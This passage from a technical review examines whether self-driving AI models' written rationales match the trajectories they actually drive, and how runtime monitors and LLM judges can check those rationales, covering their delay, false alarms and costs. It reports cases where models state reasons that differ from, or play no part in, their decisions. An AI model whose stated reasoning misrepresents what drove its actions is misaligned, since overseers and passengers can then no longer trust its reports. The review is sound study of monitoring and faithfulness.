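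In the first row, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's rationale moved the trajectory hardly any further than paraphrasing it did. The text seems to make a visible difference to the trajectory only when it contradicts the images. An accurate rationale may therefore have had no effect on what the car did, even though a false one in its place would have changed the trajectory.

### Removing the object and comparing left with right

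Manalu and colleagues also changed the scene without editing the text. They took an object that a rationale had named, erased it from every camera view along with its shadow and reflections, and let the model generate a new rationale and trajectory. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo 1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA. The new rationales never treated the missing object as present, which is good evidence that the models identify these objects from the images.

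The trajectory did not always change with the rationale. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first generated a rationale for nudging right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, the rationale was to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed almost the same. The paper does not report how often this happened, so such cases may be rare.

Its third test compares the side the model states with the side where its trajectory ends, and needs no intervention. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, and 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, which is slightly worse than chance. The typical endpoints of "left" and "right" trajectories were 7 m apart for AutoVLA and 1 cm apart for Alpamayo 1.5.

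AutoVLA's stated decision matched its trajectory in 187 of 202 cases on the nuScenes images, but this agreement is not evidence of faithfulness. The model receives a driving instruction as an input, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a left turn. The editing experiment also suggests that the stated decision has little effect on the trajectory. On the same images, replacing the decision with one from another scene moved the trajectory only 1 cm more than paraphrasing it did.

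Alpamayo's failure is also less clear than it looks, because the comparison doesn't account for curves in the road. The result could come from a model that ignores "left" and "right" or from one that nudges correctly on winding roads.

### Why the two studies disagree about Alpamayo 1.5

Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's text strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues call it weak. The simulator may be one reason they disagree. If unfamiliar images weaken the model's vision, the text should matter more in CARLA than on real roads. In CARLA, a shift of 35 cm after two seconds would grow to about 3.5 m by the end of a 6.4-second trajectory if the extra braking stayed constant, because the shift grows with the square of time. On real images, rewriting the decision moved the endpoint by 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did. By this rough estimate, the effect is larger in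 the simulator, but by less than a factor of two.

Most of the disagreement comes from how the effect is measured. Nguyen and colleagues report Cohen's *d*, the average shift divided by the variation between measurements. A value near 1 counts as large, but *d* measures how consistent an effect is, so even a small shift gets a high value if it occurs nearly every time. Manalu and colleagues divide by the effect of losing all vision, which is so large that almost any other effect looks small in comparison. A shift of about 2 m at the end of a trajectory would be large for a nudge but very small for an emergency stop.

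A better measure would compare the trajectory's actual shift with the shift expected if the model had followed the new text. In the running example, changing from braking at 1.5 m/s² to holding speed shifts the trajectory by an ADE of about 9 m. An average shift of 0.64 m would be very small for that change, but the paper's average also includes edits that should move the trajectory much less. Neither study reports the ratio of actual to expected shift.

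The studies also differ in the texts they inserted. Nguyen and colleagues used only texts about speed. Manalu and colleagues changed the speed, direction or both in the text but did not report results for each kind of change separately, and their ADE cannot show whether the car moved as the text described. Alpamayo 1.5 might follow its text on speed but ignore it on direction. That would fit both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly.

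On one scene, *CausalDriveBench* replaced Alpamayo 1.5's rationale with several texts that demanded incompatible manoeuvres, and the trajectory never changed. This is unsurprising after the experiment with the stopped car, and one scene can't settle the question. The paper found almost no correlation ($r = -0.1$) between how well 13 models answered causal questions and how accurately they planned, but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. A comparison between models also doesn't show whether any one of them uses its own text.

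### What noisy cameras show

Editing a rationale requires access to the inside of the model. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of NVIDIA used a method that needs only the outputs. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, then again with artificial fog, darkness, glare or sensor noise, and recorded whether the rationale changed by even one word. The trajectory moved an average of 21.8 m when the rationale changed and 4.1 m when it didn't, a 5.3-fold difference.

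Those distances are the square root of the summed squared distances at all 64 waypoints. Dividing them by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives the root-mean-square distance per waypoint, which was about 2.7 m when the text changed and 0.5 m when it did not.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj report a correlation of 0.53 between changes in the text and shifts in the trajectory for individual samples, and 0.99 across the eight kinds of disturbance. The higher figure comes from only eight pairs of averages, each covering almost 2,000 scenes, and averaging removes nearly all the differences between scenes. Heavy noise disturbs both outputs more than light noise does, so the averages could correlate strongly even if the text and the trajectory were otherwise unrelated.

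The lower correlation matters more to anyone judging a single rationale. Its square is about 0.28, so a change in the text accounts for about 28% of the variation in how far trajectories moved. The severity of the noise cannot explain all of this correlation, because it also appears within each kind of disturbance, ranging from 0.64 in light fog to 0.38 under the heaviest noise. In darkness, 39% of the texts changed, although the average error against the recorded drive rose by only 5 cm.

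Priyadershi and Frtunikj fixed the random seed, which avoids one problem with the "silent failures" that Mayumu and colleagues counted, but the length of the text may still affect the trajectory. Generating a longer text uses more random numbers, so unless the seed is reset before the decoder starts, the decoder will begin from different noise. The trajectory would then change whenever the text changed length, regardless of its meaning. Even without this problem, the result would be a correlation, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge, because a disturbed representation of the scene could affect both the text and the trajectory without either one controlling the other.

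They also ran the same model with its text suppressed. The average error was 2.06 m with rationales, 11.8% lower than the 2.33 m without them. Generating text therefore helps Alpamayo-R1, but some of the benefit may come from having any text at all in the expected place, regardless of its content. In experiments by Manalu and colleagues, deleting this model's text moved the trajectory 0.22 m more than paraphrasing it did, while replacing the text with dots moved the trajectory only 0.03 m more than paraphrasing.

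### The decoupling hypothesis

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, make the strongest case against rationales. They hypothesize that current training produces reasoning as a by-product, while the trajectory comes mainly from shortcuts in the car's own data. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. To test it, they trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, on about 50,000 driving samples, withholding different information from each version. They scored each version out of 100, combining accuracy and safety over three seconds.

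| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, car data and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images and car data | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Car data only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning | 54.6 | 79.2 |

"Car data" means the car's speed, recent path and navigation goal, which the model receives as text. The third version had no cameras and drove as well as the first.

Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether any one of them uses its reasoning. The objection is sound in principle, but Song and colleagues did test a fixed model. When they replaced the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, the open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. They also mirrored the recorded path so that a car that had been drifting left appeared to have drifted right. The planned manoeuvre switched sides too, but the reasoning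 still described the correct direction in every sample they inspected.

This is convincing evidence about these models but weaker evidence about driving models in general, because a benchmark on which a blind model scores 92.5 hardly tests vision or reasoning. Most cars keep doing what they were doing over three seconds, and their speed and recent path are enough to predict that. Scenes where the right action departs from the recent past, such as when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, would be a harder test of the hypothesis. Alpamayo 1.5 is a partial counterexample, since its trajectory does respond to the meaning of its text. Its training included a reward for agreement between the two, whereas Song and colleagues' reinforcement learning rewarded accurate positions and speeds and the correct output format.

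### Making the decision pass through named concepts

Another option is to build the explanation into the decision so that the planner cannot bypass it. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2026) does this with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), developed by researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional.

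CW-Net modifies an existing planner that scores 146 candidate trajectories and picks the best. For each candidate $\tau$, the original network $E$ combines the trajectory with an encoding $h$ of the scene. A new classifier $C$ turns the result into scores for eight to ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A final layer $R'$ rates the candidate from those scores alone:

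$$\hat\tau = \arg\max_{\tau}\, R'\bigl(C(E(h,\tau))\bigr) .$$

The driver sees the concept scores on a screen. $R'$ has no other input, so anything that influenced the choice between candidates must have passed through those scores. Alpamayo's decoder, by contrast, has direct access to the images. Driving performance with $R'$ stayed within 1% of the original planner's.

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net in a real car on a private track. In one test the car stopped reliably for a cyclist, while CW-Net's score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The safety driver noticed and began engaging the self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that this caution was justified, because the planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to receive cyclists as an input. A separate emergency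 system had applied the brakes.

A written rationale such as "stop for the cyclist" would have been true and matched what the car did, but it would have hidden the fact that the planner was about to run the cyclist over. This real-world case shows that a rationale can correctly explain the car's behaviour and still be the wrong explanation of the model's decision.

In another test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before the car stopped. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with the same score. The explanation "approaching stopped vehicle" was false, since there was no vehicle, but it was apparently faithful to the planner, as with the red poster mistaken for a stop sign.

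The scores certainly determine the decision, but the concept names may not describe what the scores represent. On average, only 23% of the classifier's reports of a concept were correct, and it found 77% of the real cases. If the scores are so often wrong and the car still drives as well as before, the final layer is probably using them to carry information that their names don't describe. Also, in a third test, where the car would not move near parked vehicles, the team used a version of CW-Net whose classifier runs alongside the decision, so the decision can bypass it just as it can bypass a rationale.

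The short list of concepts also limits CW-Net. The list includes "close to a traffic light" but not the light's colour, so CW-Net could neither make nor reveal the error in "slow down for the lead vehicle and the red light". Kenny and colleagues expect the method to extend to vision-language-action models, but they have not tested it on one.

### Is a rationale worth checking?

The sceptical view follows from the work of Song and colleagues. If the trajectory comes from the car's speed and recent path, the rationale played no part in the driving, and checking it only improves a description. Checking may even do harm, because a checked rationale looks more trustworthy as an account of the decision, though the check provides no evidence that it is one. On this view, engineers should check the trajectory instead.

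Nguyen and colleagues give the best reason to check a rationale's accuracy anyway. Where the text does influence the driving, a false rationale is itself a hazard, and their proposal to intercept it before it reaches the decoder makes sense. Priyadershi and Frtunikj add that even if the text has no influence, its instability can be a sign of disturbed vision that also affects the trajectory. Passengers and accident investigators may also act on a false statement, whether or not it influenced the driving.

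The sceptics are right that a verified rationale does not show why the car acted, but it can still be useful. How useful depends on the model, so developers should run the text-replacement test before they design the check. In Alpamayo 1.5, stopping a false "the road is clear" from reaching the decoder could save a pedestrian at the kerb. Correcting the same words in ORION would improve the record of the drive, but there is no reason to expect that it would make the car brake.

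## How much delay does a check add?

A check can stop a false "the road is clear" from reaching the trajectory decoder only if it finishes before the decoder starts. The car in the running example moves at 15 m/s, so it travels 3.75 m during a 250 ms delay and 15 m during a one-second delay.

The total delay comes from five steps. The driving model writes the rationale, the checker extracts claims from it, gathers evidence and judges each claim, and the car acts on the verdict. Researchers have timed the writing and the judging fairly well, but there are few figures for the other three steps.

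### Waiting for the rationale

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a longer rationale takes more time to write. *Alpamayo-R1* reports 99 ms from images to trajectory on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card. Processing the images and other inputs took 20 ms, writing 40 tokens of reasoning took 70 ms, and decoding the trajectory took 9 ms. A version without reasoning took 29 ms.

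The model that NVIDIA released is much slower. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took about four seconds to produce one trajectory on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI development. The model wrote ten tokens per second, so a typical rationale of 11 to 20 tokens took one to two seconds. The model page for z-lab's *Alpamayo R1 10B*, a faster version, gives 704 ms for the released model on what appears to be the same type of card as in the original paper.

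Some of the gap between 99 and 704 ms probably comes from differences in set-up. The released model processes 16 images from four cameras and refines the trajectory in ten steps. Most experiments in the original paper used two cameras, and the version timed there took five steps. That version may also have been smaller, since many of the paper's experiments used a model with 0.5 billion parameters. So 99 ms is not a safe assumption when planning a check around the released model.

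None of these machines is an in-car computer. In August 2026, NVIDIA still described the Alpamayo models as teacher models that run in data centres and that developers can use to train smaller models for vehicles. The newer Alpamayo 2 Edge takes 160 to 190 ms to produce a trajectory from images on DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA's in-car computer, according to the summary of the company's November announcement. The car travels 2.4 to 2.9 m in that time, before any check begins. The summary gives a single range for all driving, although the time should depend on whether the model writes a rationale.

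Making a rationale easier to check can also add delay. Replacing "there is a safe gap" with a measured distance and closing speed might add a dozen tokens. At the speed in *Alpamayo-R1*, those tokens would take about 21 ms, which seems well worth it. On the DGX Spark, they would take 1.2 seconds.

### A rule or a second model?

In their tests of Commit2Drive, Zhang and colleagues timed each stage of three driving models on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The table gives median times per step in milliseconds, excluding the simulator and the car's controls.

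| Stage | ORION | MindDrive | Commit2Drive | Commit2Drive, decision from a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing the images | 165.6 | 185.3 | 189.8 | 177.0 |
| Stating the decision | 79.6 | 34.5 | 35.5 | 5.4 |
| Planning the trajectory | 5.8 | 26.3 | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| Whole step | 251.1 | 246.2 | 259.8 | 216.7 |

In the last column, two simple rules replace the language model's decision. One makes the car stop or slow at a red light that applies to its lane, and the other makes it stop when the time to collision with a hazard is too short. Both use objects that the perception stage has already found, so they take only 5.4 ms. With the rules, the driving score on ten routes fell from 53.09 to 51.57.

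Comparing "the light is red" with an existing detection takes a similar calculation to these rules, so it should also take a few milliseconds, or less than 10 cm of travel. A second model that processes the images itself would take much longer. If it resembled one of these three, it would need another 166 to 190 ms for perception and 35 to 80 ms for its verdict, about as much as the driving model takes in total. It could save most of that time by reusing the driving model's perception, but then it would miss whatever that perception missed.

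The rule-based version's total is 43 ms lower than the ordinary total, but this somewhat overstates the time the rules save. Perception accounts for 13 ms of the difference, and the rules do not replace it. They trigger only in certain scenes, where perception may have been faster.

### Judges that think before they answer

Yu and colleagues timed their monitors on the 100 reliable rationales in their benchmark. The driving model produces a new plan every 100 ms, so a monitor that checks every plan in turn can take at most 100 ms per check.

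| Monitor | Hardware | Median time | 95% finish within | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | One core of an Intel Xeon Gold 6248 | 2.1 ms | 2.5 ms | None |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | Hosted service | 102 ms | 156 ms | None |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Hosted service | 3.75 s | 12.3 s | 691 |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | One A100 graphics card | 30.5 s | 45.6 s | 4,757 |
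| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | Hosted service, in batches | Not reported | Not reported | 391 |

The most accurate judge, Opus, is the one without a time, because the batch service does not report how long each query takes.

Qwen3.5-4B took eight times as long as DeepSeek, despite being a small model. Both generated roughly 150 to 190 tokens per second, but Qwen generated seven times as many tokens, nearly all of them hidden reasoning before the answer. A smaller judge therefore doesn't save much time if it generates more reasoning. Jev is fast because it generates no text, but it was also the least accurate of the four judges.

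Better evidence adds little delay by comparison. Jev's median was 93 ms with raw trajectory points, and the longer prompt with lane measurements added about 9 ms. However, Yu and colleagues started timing when the monitor sent the query, so these figures exclude fetching the map, finding the route and writing the prompt. The judges also receive no images, so the times apply to comparing text with a trajectory. A judge that had to examine the road would take longer.

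These times also exclude acting on the check's result. Yu and colleagues scored recorded plans, so no alarm triggered braking, and Zhang and colleagues left the controls out of their measurements. A real car needs more time to switch to a fallback plan and build up brake pressure.

### What the delay means for the pedestrian

Suppose the model in the running example outputs "carry on, the light is green" and keeps the car at 15 m/s as the pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 m ahead. An omission check raises an alarm, and the car brakes to stop before reaching the pedestrian. Each second of delay leaves the car 15 m less to stop in, so it has to brake harder.

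| Delay before braking starts | Distance travelled | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 0.1 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 100 ms | 1.5 m | 2.9 m/s² |
| 250 ms | 3.75 m | 3.1 m/s² |
| 1 s | 15 m | 4.5 m/s² |
| 1.7 s | 25.5 m | 7.8 m/s² |
| 3.75 s | 56 m | Too late |

A car can brake at about 8 m/s² on a dry road, so the system has about 1.7 seconds for everything, including running the driving model. A 250 ms delay makes little difference here. It would matter far more if the pedestrian were 18 m ahead, because the car needs 14 m to stop even at full braking and would have only about a quarter of a second to spare. DeepSeek's median verdict would come when the car was already 16 m past the pedestrian's position.

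### Before, alongside or after

A blocking check has to finish before the car uses the new trajectory, so the car follows its previous plan in the meantime. Alpamayo's plans cover 6.4 seconds, so the previous plan won't run out, but the car reacts later to anything new. Adding Jev's 102 ms to every plan from *Alpamayo-R1* would double the reaction time to about 200 ms, even when the rationale was sound. Blocking therefore suits checks that take a few milliseconds.

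A blocking check can also do some of its work while the driving model is writing its rationale, which takes the model in *Alpamayo-R1* 90 ms. A separate detector that starts processing the images when the driving model does will add no delay if it finishes in that time and has its own processor. The checker can also start on a partly written rationale, checking "the lead vehicle" before the model has written "and the red light". A check that the text agrees with the trajectory has to wait for the trajectory.

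The delay also depends on where the check sits. To catch a false statement before it influences the trajectory, the system has to pause between the language model and the decoder. Alternatively, the decoder can run during the check. If the check rejects the text, the system can correct it and decode again, which would add another 9 ms plus the time to process the new words.

A parallel check runs while the car drives and interrupts if it finds a problem. It adds no delay to sound plans, but a bad plan controls the car until the check interrupts it. Jeon and colleagues point out that even a four-second delay may be acceptable for a reasoning model, because developers often run such models together with a lightweight driving model. This complicates checking explanations, because the explanation may describe the reasoning model's plan while the lightweight model is steering.

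An offline check runs after the drive, so its delay doesn't affect the car, and it can use evidence that didn't exist during the drive. A Chinese trade-press report, Leiphone's *英伟达博客发声*, describes two versions of AlpaJudge, the judge that NVIDIA used in developing Alpamayo 2 Edge. One compares the rationale with a reference text and receives no images. The other works without a reference text. Its inputs include the car's future manoeuvres, so it can score recordings and training examples but cannot run during the drive.

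Offline checks still take computing time. At ten plans per second, an hour of driving can produce 36,000 rationales. Qwen3.5-4B takes 30.5 seconds to check each one, so checking them all one after another would take 305 hours. Processing many at once would be much faster, but engineers would probably still check only a sample.

### A verdict on a plan that is gone

If the car replans every 100 ms, it drives only about 1.5 m of each trajectory before the next one replaces it. By the time DeepSeek's verdict arrives, the driving model has produced 37 newer plans. Running 38 copies of the judge would give every plan a verdict, but each verdict would be just as late.

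Acting on an old verdict can be dangerous. Suppose the rationale is "slow down for the red light" while the light is green, and the judge correctly rejects it 3.75 seconds later. The light may have turned red by then. If the system responds by discarding the model's current reason to slow down, the car could run the red light.

Some errors last long enough for a slow judge to be useful. ORION's phantom car, always 30 m ahead, could easily still be in the rationale four seconds later. Each verdict should therefore carry the time of the images it concerns and apply to a single claim, not a whole plan. Before acting on a verdict, the system can use a rule to check, within a few milliseconds, whether the latest rationale still contains the claim and the latest detections still contradict it.

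Yu and colleagues suggest that checking every plan may be unnecessary because consecutive plans overlap for several seconds, but they don't specify how often to check. If one judge checks a plan every 3.75 seconds, an error that lasts one second has only about a 27% chance of being in a plan it checks. Overlap also doesn't guarantee that the plans agree, since Commit2Drive's stated decision differed from the motion driven in about half of all frames.

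### Ways to save time

Skipping the rationale saves the most time, and Alpamayo 2 Edge does this in routine driving. According to Leiphone, it outputs a short marker instead but still processes the images and plans a trajectory. NVIDIA has not described a separate classifier that decides which scenes are routine, so a model that misses a pedestrian may also treat the scene as routine, leaving the checker no text to examine. The checker should treat the marker as a claim that nothing requires a reaction and test that claim with an independent planner.

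When the model does write something, checking only the risky claims saves time. "The road is clear" should be checked first, because in simulation that false text made Alpamayo 1.5 hit pedestrians. A needless "slow down for the parked car" usually does less harm. This ranking can be wrong, though, because braking for something imaginary can cause a rear-end collision if another vehicle is close behind.

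A fast filter can also be used to choose which rationales go to a slow judge. Label matching takes 2.1 ms but makes a poor filter, because it would let most mismatches through. Jev with lane measurements would be better, as it flagged 45 of the 100 pairs that Yu and colleagues tested, including 23 of the 26 mismatches. If DeepSeek judged only those 45, the average time per pair would fall from 3.75 to about 1.8 seconds, and the two together would catch between 18 and 21 mismatches, compared with 21 for DeepSeek alone.

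This average is misleading because only the pairs that Jev clears get an answer in a tenth of a second. Every real alarm still has to go through DeepSeek and arrives slightly later than it would without the filter. The filter therefore saves computation but doesn't make the car react sooner. For that, the car would have to respond mildly to Jev's verdict, for instance by not accelerating, until DeepSeek confirms or cancels the alarm.

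Inspecting only part of the image reduces the work of gathering evidence, as in the planner probing by Pham Cong and colleagues. A rationale check could enlarge only the traffic light that the explanation mentions. It would miss anything important elsewhere in the image, so this approach is better for checking objects the explanation names than for finding ones it omits. With planner probing, the percentage of time saved may also be smaller than the percentage of pixels saved, because later rounds have to wait for earlier ones.

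Consecutive images are nearly identical, so a model can reuse earlier results. The faster version from z-lab caches results between frames and takes 155 ms instead of 704 ms. Its trajectory error also fell, from 1.869 to 1.662 m. A checker can reuse its verdicts too, but each needs an expiry time. "There is a parked car on the right" may stay true for several seconds, while a verdict on a traffic light's colour can be wrong by the next frame.

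Extracted claims can stay valid much longer than verdicts, because the meaning of a sentence doesn't depend on the scene. In the clips that Feng and colleagues examined, 78% of Alpamayo's rationales repeated an earlier one word for word. A checker could store the claims for each known sentence and use a slow language model only for new sentences. A mistake in the stored claims would recur whenever the sentence did, but a person could review the claims for a few hundred sentences before the car first drove.

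Jeon and colleagues found another way to reduce delay in systems that generate several candidate trajectories. The released Alpamayo model writes a separate rationale for each candidate. Sharing one rationale among six candidates and using a faster decoder cut the time on the DGX Spark from 13.33 to 4.10 seconds, while the best candidate's error rose only from 0.725 to 0.743 m. A checker would also have one text to verify instead of six. However, the system could no longer discard a false rationale and use a candidate that came with a true one.

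## How many alarms are false, and what do they cost?

A monitor that is fast enough to brake the car can also brake it unnecessarily. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound rationales that raise an alarm. If nearly every rationale is sound, a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still have low precision, meaning that most of its alarms are false.

### Where false alarms come from

False alarms have at least five causes. Brief errors are much easier to filter out than persistent ones.

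| Cause | Example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier error | The detector misses the pedestrian that the rationale correctly names | One frame, or as long as the person is hard to detect |
| Occlusion | A parked van hides the pedestrian from the lidar but not from the driving model's camera | Until the car passes the van |
| Clocks out of step | The rationale cites a red light, which turns green before the verifier's image | As long as the offset |
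| Vague wording | The rationale is "proceed with caution", and the car speeds up slightly | As long as the model repeats the phrase |
| Disagreement about relevance | An omission check expects the rationale to mention someone on the far pavement | As long as the person is in range |

Even a good detector is unstable from frame to frame. When Pham Cong and colleagues shifted the camera image by a single pixel, their braking controller chose a different action on 0.8% to 1.3% of frames. At ten frames a second, that would be roughly 290 to 470 changed decisions an hour with no change on the road.

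Clock errors are more predictable. If the verifier runs ten checks a second and its image is 200 ms newer than the driving model's, each change of a traffic light produces about two wrong verdicts before the errors stop.

Disagreement about relevance is harder to fix, because it affects what counts as a false alarm. In the hazardous scenes that Yu and colleagues collected, a second annotator agreed with the first about whether a rationale was reliable in only 13 of 19 cases. People will therefore disagree about whether some alarms in such scenes are false.

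### Why benchmark precision does not carry over to the road

Let $\pi$ be the share of cases that are faulty, $r$ the monitor's recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)} .$$

Every row of the table has the same assumed recall (80%) and false-alarm rate (10%), and only the share of faulty cases differs. The 26% in the first row is the share of mismatches among the reliable rationales in DriveAlignBench.

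| Faulty cases | Right alarms per 10,000 checks | False alarms per 10,000 checks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2,080 | 740 | 74% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

The assumed rates are realistic for current monitors. With DeepSeek as the judge, the lane-aware monitor caught 81% of the mismatches and flagged 9.5% of the consistent pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 5.4% of the consistent pairs. But if 1% of cases were faulty, its precision would fall from 84% on the benchmark to about 13%.

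The true share of faulty cases in ordinary driving is unknown, since DriveAlignBench deliberately covers a wide variety of scenes. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on the road, since much ordinary driving consists of following a lane or another car. But if 1% of cases were faulty, the rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for even half the alarms to be right.

The benchmark's 74 consistent pairs are too few to show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.8%, which would take about 370 independent sound cases without a false alarm. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on the 74 pairs, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%.

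### From rates to alarms per hour

A verifier that runs ten checks a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% gives 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Passengers would not put up with a car that braked at every false alarm.

If errors were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to $0.01^3 \times 36{,}000 \approx 0.04$ an hour, or about one every 28 hours. It would also add a delay of 200 ms between the first check and the third, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m.

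Errors in consecutive frames are not independent, though, because the images are nearly identical. If each false verdict has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 360 false verdicts an hour come in about 36 bursts, 29 of which last at least three checks. The rule would then leave 29 false alarms an hour, roughly 800 times the number calculated for independent errors.

Yu and colleagues tested such rules, and their published precision and recall imply that requiring two alarms in a row cut Qwen3.5-4B's false alarms from 16 to two among 67 consistent pairs. Requiring a third alarm removed neither of those two and lowered recall from 60% to 44%. Part of the judge's error was probably random, because it sampled its answers randomly. A second check is good at removing random errors, but it can't remove errors caused by the road or by the wording of the rationale.

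Taking a majority vote over three or five checks gave lower precision and lower recall than using a single check. The earlier checks judged earlier plans, and the model's plan may have changed since then.

### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is right. Acting on a false alarm costs $C_{\text{false}}$, and ignoring a right one costs $C_{\text{miss}}$. Acting is better when its expected cost, $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, is lower than the expected cost of doing nothing, $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. This gives the threshold

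$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}} .$$

If a missed error is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should act on any alarm with more than a 10% chance of being right.

A monitor needs a separate threshold for each possible response, because each response has its own costs. If a response prevents only part of the harm, $C_{\text{miss}}$ should include only that part. The costs below are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how the calculation works.

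| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm prevented if it is right | Act if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the plan for review | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
| Withhold the explanation from the passenger | 0.1 | 2 | 5% |
| Slow down gently | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Switch to a fallback planner | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Brake hard to a stop | 40 | 40 | 50% |

Logging a false alarm takes some storage and a reviewer's time. Withholding a sound explanation deprives the passenger of information. It doesn't change the trajectory if the system only hides the text from the screen, but removing the text from the decoder's input could change how a model like Alpamayo 1.5 drives. Slowing down delays everyone a little. A fallback planner may drive worse than the model it replaces, and the switch itself can go wrong. Hard braking can prevent the most harm, but it can also cause a collision.

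With these costs, an alarm that has a 74% chance of being right justifies hard braking, but if the chance is 7%, the same alarm should only be logged, with nothing shown on the screen. If an engineer set the responses using benchmark precision, the car would brake hard for alarms that are false 93% of the time.

When $p$ exceeds a response's threshold, that response is better than doing nothing, but another may be better still. At $p = 30\%$, switching to the fallback planner has an expected benefit of $0.3 \times 15 - 0.7 \times 5 = 1.0$, while slowing down gently has an expected benefit of 2.0. Costs also depend on the situation. If a lorry is following closely and the cost of slowing down needlessly rises from 1 to 10, the threshold for slowing rises from 10% to 53%.

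For any response to an alarm that affects the driving, $p$ should be the probability of a hazard, not just of an error. With Opus as the judge, the lane-aware monitor raised 25 alarms. Of these, 21 correctly identified a mismatch, but only seven involved an unsafe trajectory, so the probability of a hazard was 28%.

A judge's score is not a probability either. Yu and colleagues suggest acting only on the judge's lowest score, 1 out of 5, when the response is disruptive, such as a fallback manoeuvre. With this rule, seven of Opus's eight alarms were right, so the false-alarm rate is estimated from a single false alarm. If that rate and the detection rate stayed the same but only 1% of cases were faulty, precision would be about 17%, which is too low for a fallback planner according to the table above.

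At the other extreme, they suggest that a score of 4 or less could trigger a minor response, such as logging. At that threshold, Opus caught every mismatch but also flagged about 50 of the 74 consistent pairs. The log would then contain around two thirds of an ordinary drive, which is too much for anyone to review in full.

### What needless braking has done on real roads

The best available evidence on the harm of needless braking concerns other automated systems, several of which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated.

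NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports that robotaxis from the company Cruise contributed to ten crashes in 7,632 hard-braking events, or about one crash for every 760 events. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian. At that rate, a monitor that braked hard for all 29 false alarms an hour would contribute to a crash roughly once every 26 hours of driving. The comparison is crude because the 7,632 events include braking that was necessary.

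In its recall notice, Cruise attributed some of the braking to errors in predicting how road users close behind the car would move. In other cases the system wrongly responded to a risk ahead. A monitor should therefore check what is behind the car before braking hard. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar problem in a much smaller fleet of 258 vehicles. Hard braking contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software, stating that it may have braked harder than necessary.

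Needless slowing is not always dangerous. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers about 25,900 reports of Tesla cars slowing unexpectedly. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at motorway speeds, with nothing ahead. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, although it did not rule out a defect. But drivers usually overrode the slowdown by pressing the accelerator, and a driverless car has nobody to do that.

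The results for lorries were much worse. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 347 reports of possible false braking by Daimler lorries, including 24 with a crash, 13 with an alleged injury and one with a death. Daimler said that nearly all false activations were very brief and reduced speed by 5 mph. Both accounts could be true. Drivers are more likely to report a crash than a brief slowdown, so 24 out of 347 is not the probability that a false activation causes a crash. For a 2026 Hyundai recall, Consumer Reports gives a lower proportion of four rear-end crashes in 376 reports.

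The Cruise investigation also found that no crash or injury had resulted from the cases it reviewed of robotaxis getting stuck in the road. NHTSA noted that the risk depends heavily on where the car is, and that hazard lights came on automatically. This suggests that the threshold for triggering a gradual stop with hazard lights on may need to be much lower than for hard braking, at least on slow city streets.

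### The people who receive the alarms

Hard braking can also injure people inside the car. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, TechCrunch found that sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* adds that one Phoenix test driver missed over 150 days of work after the car braked for no known reason. Zoox drivers described the car braking for debris that did not exist.

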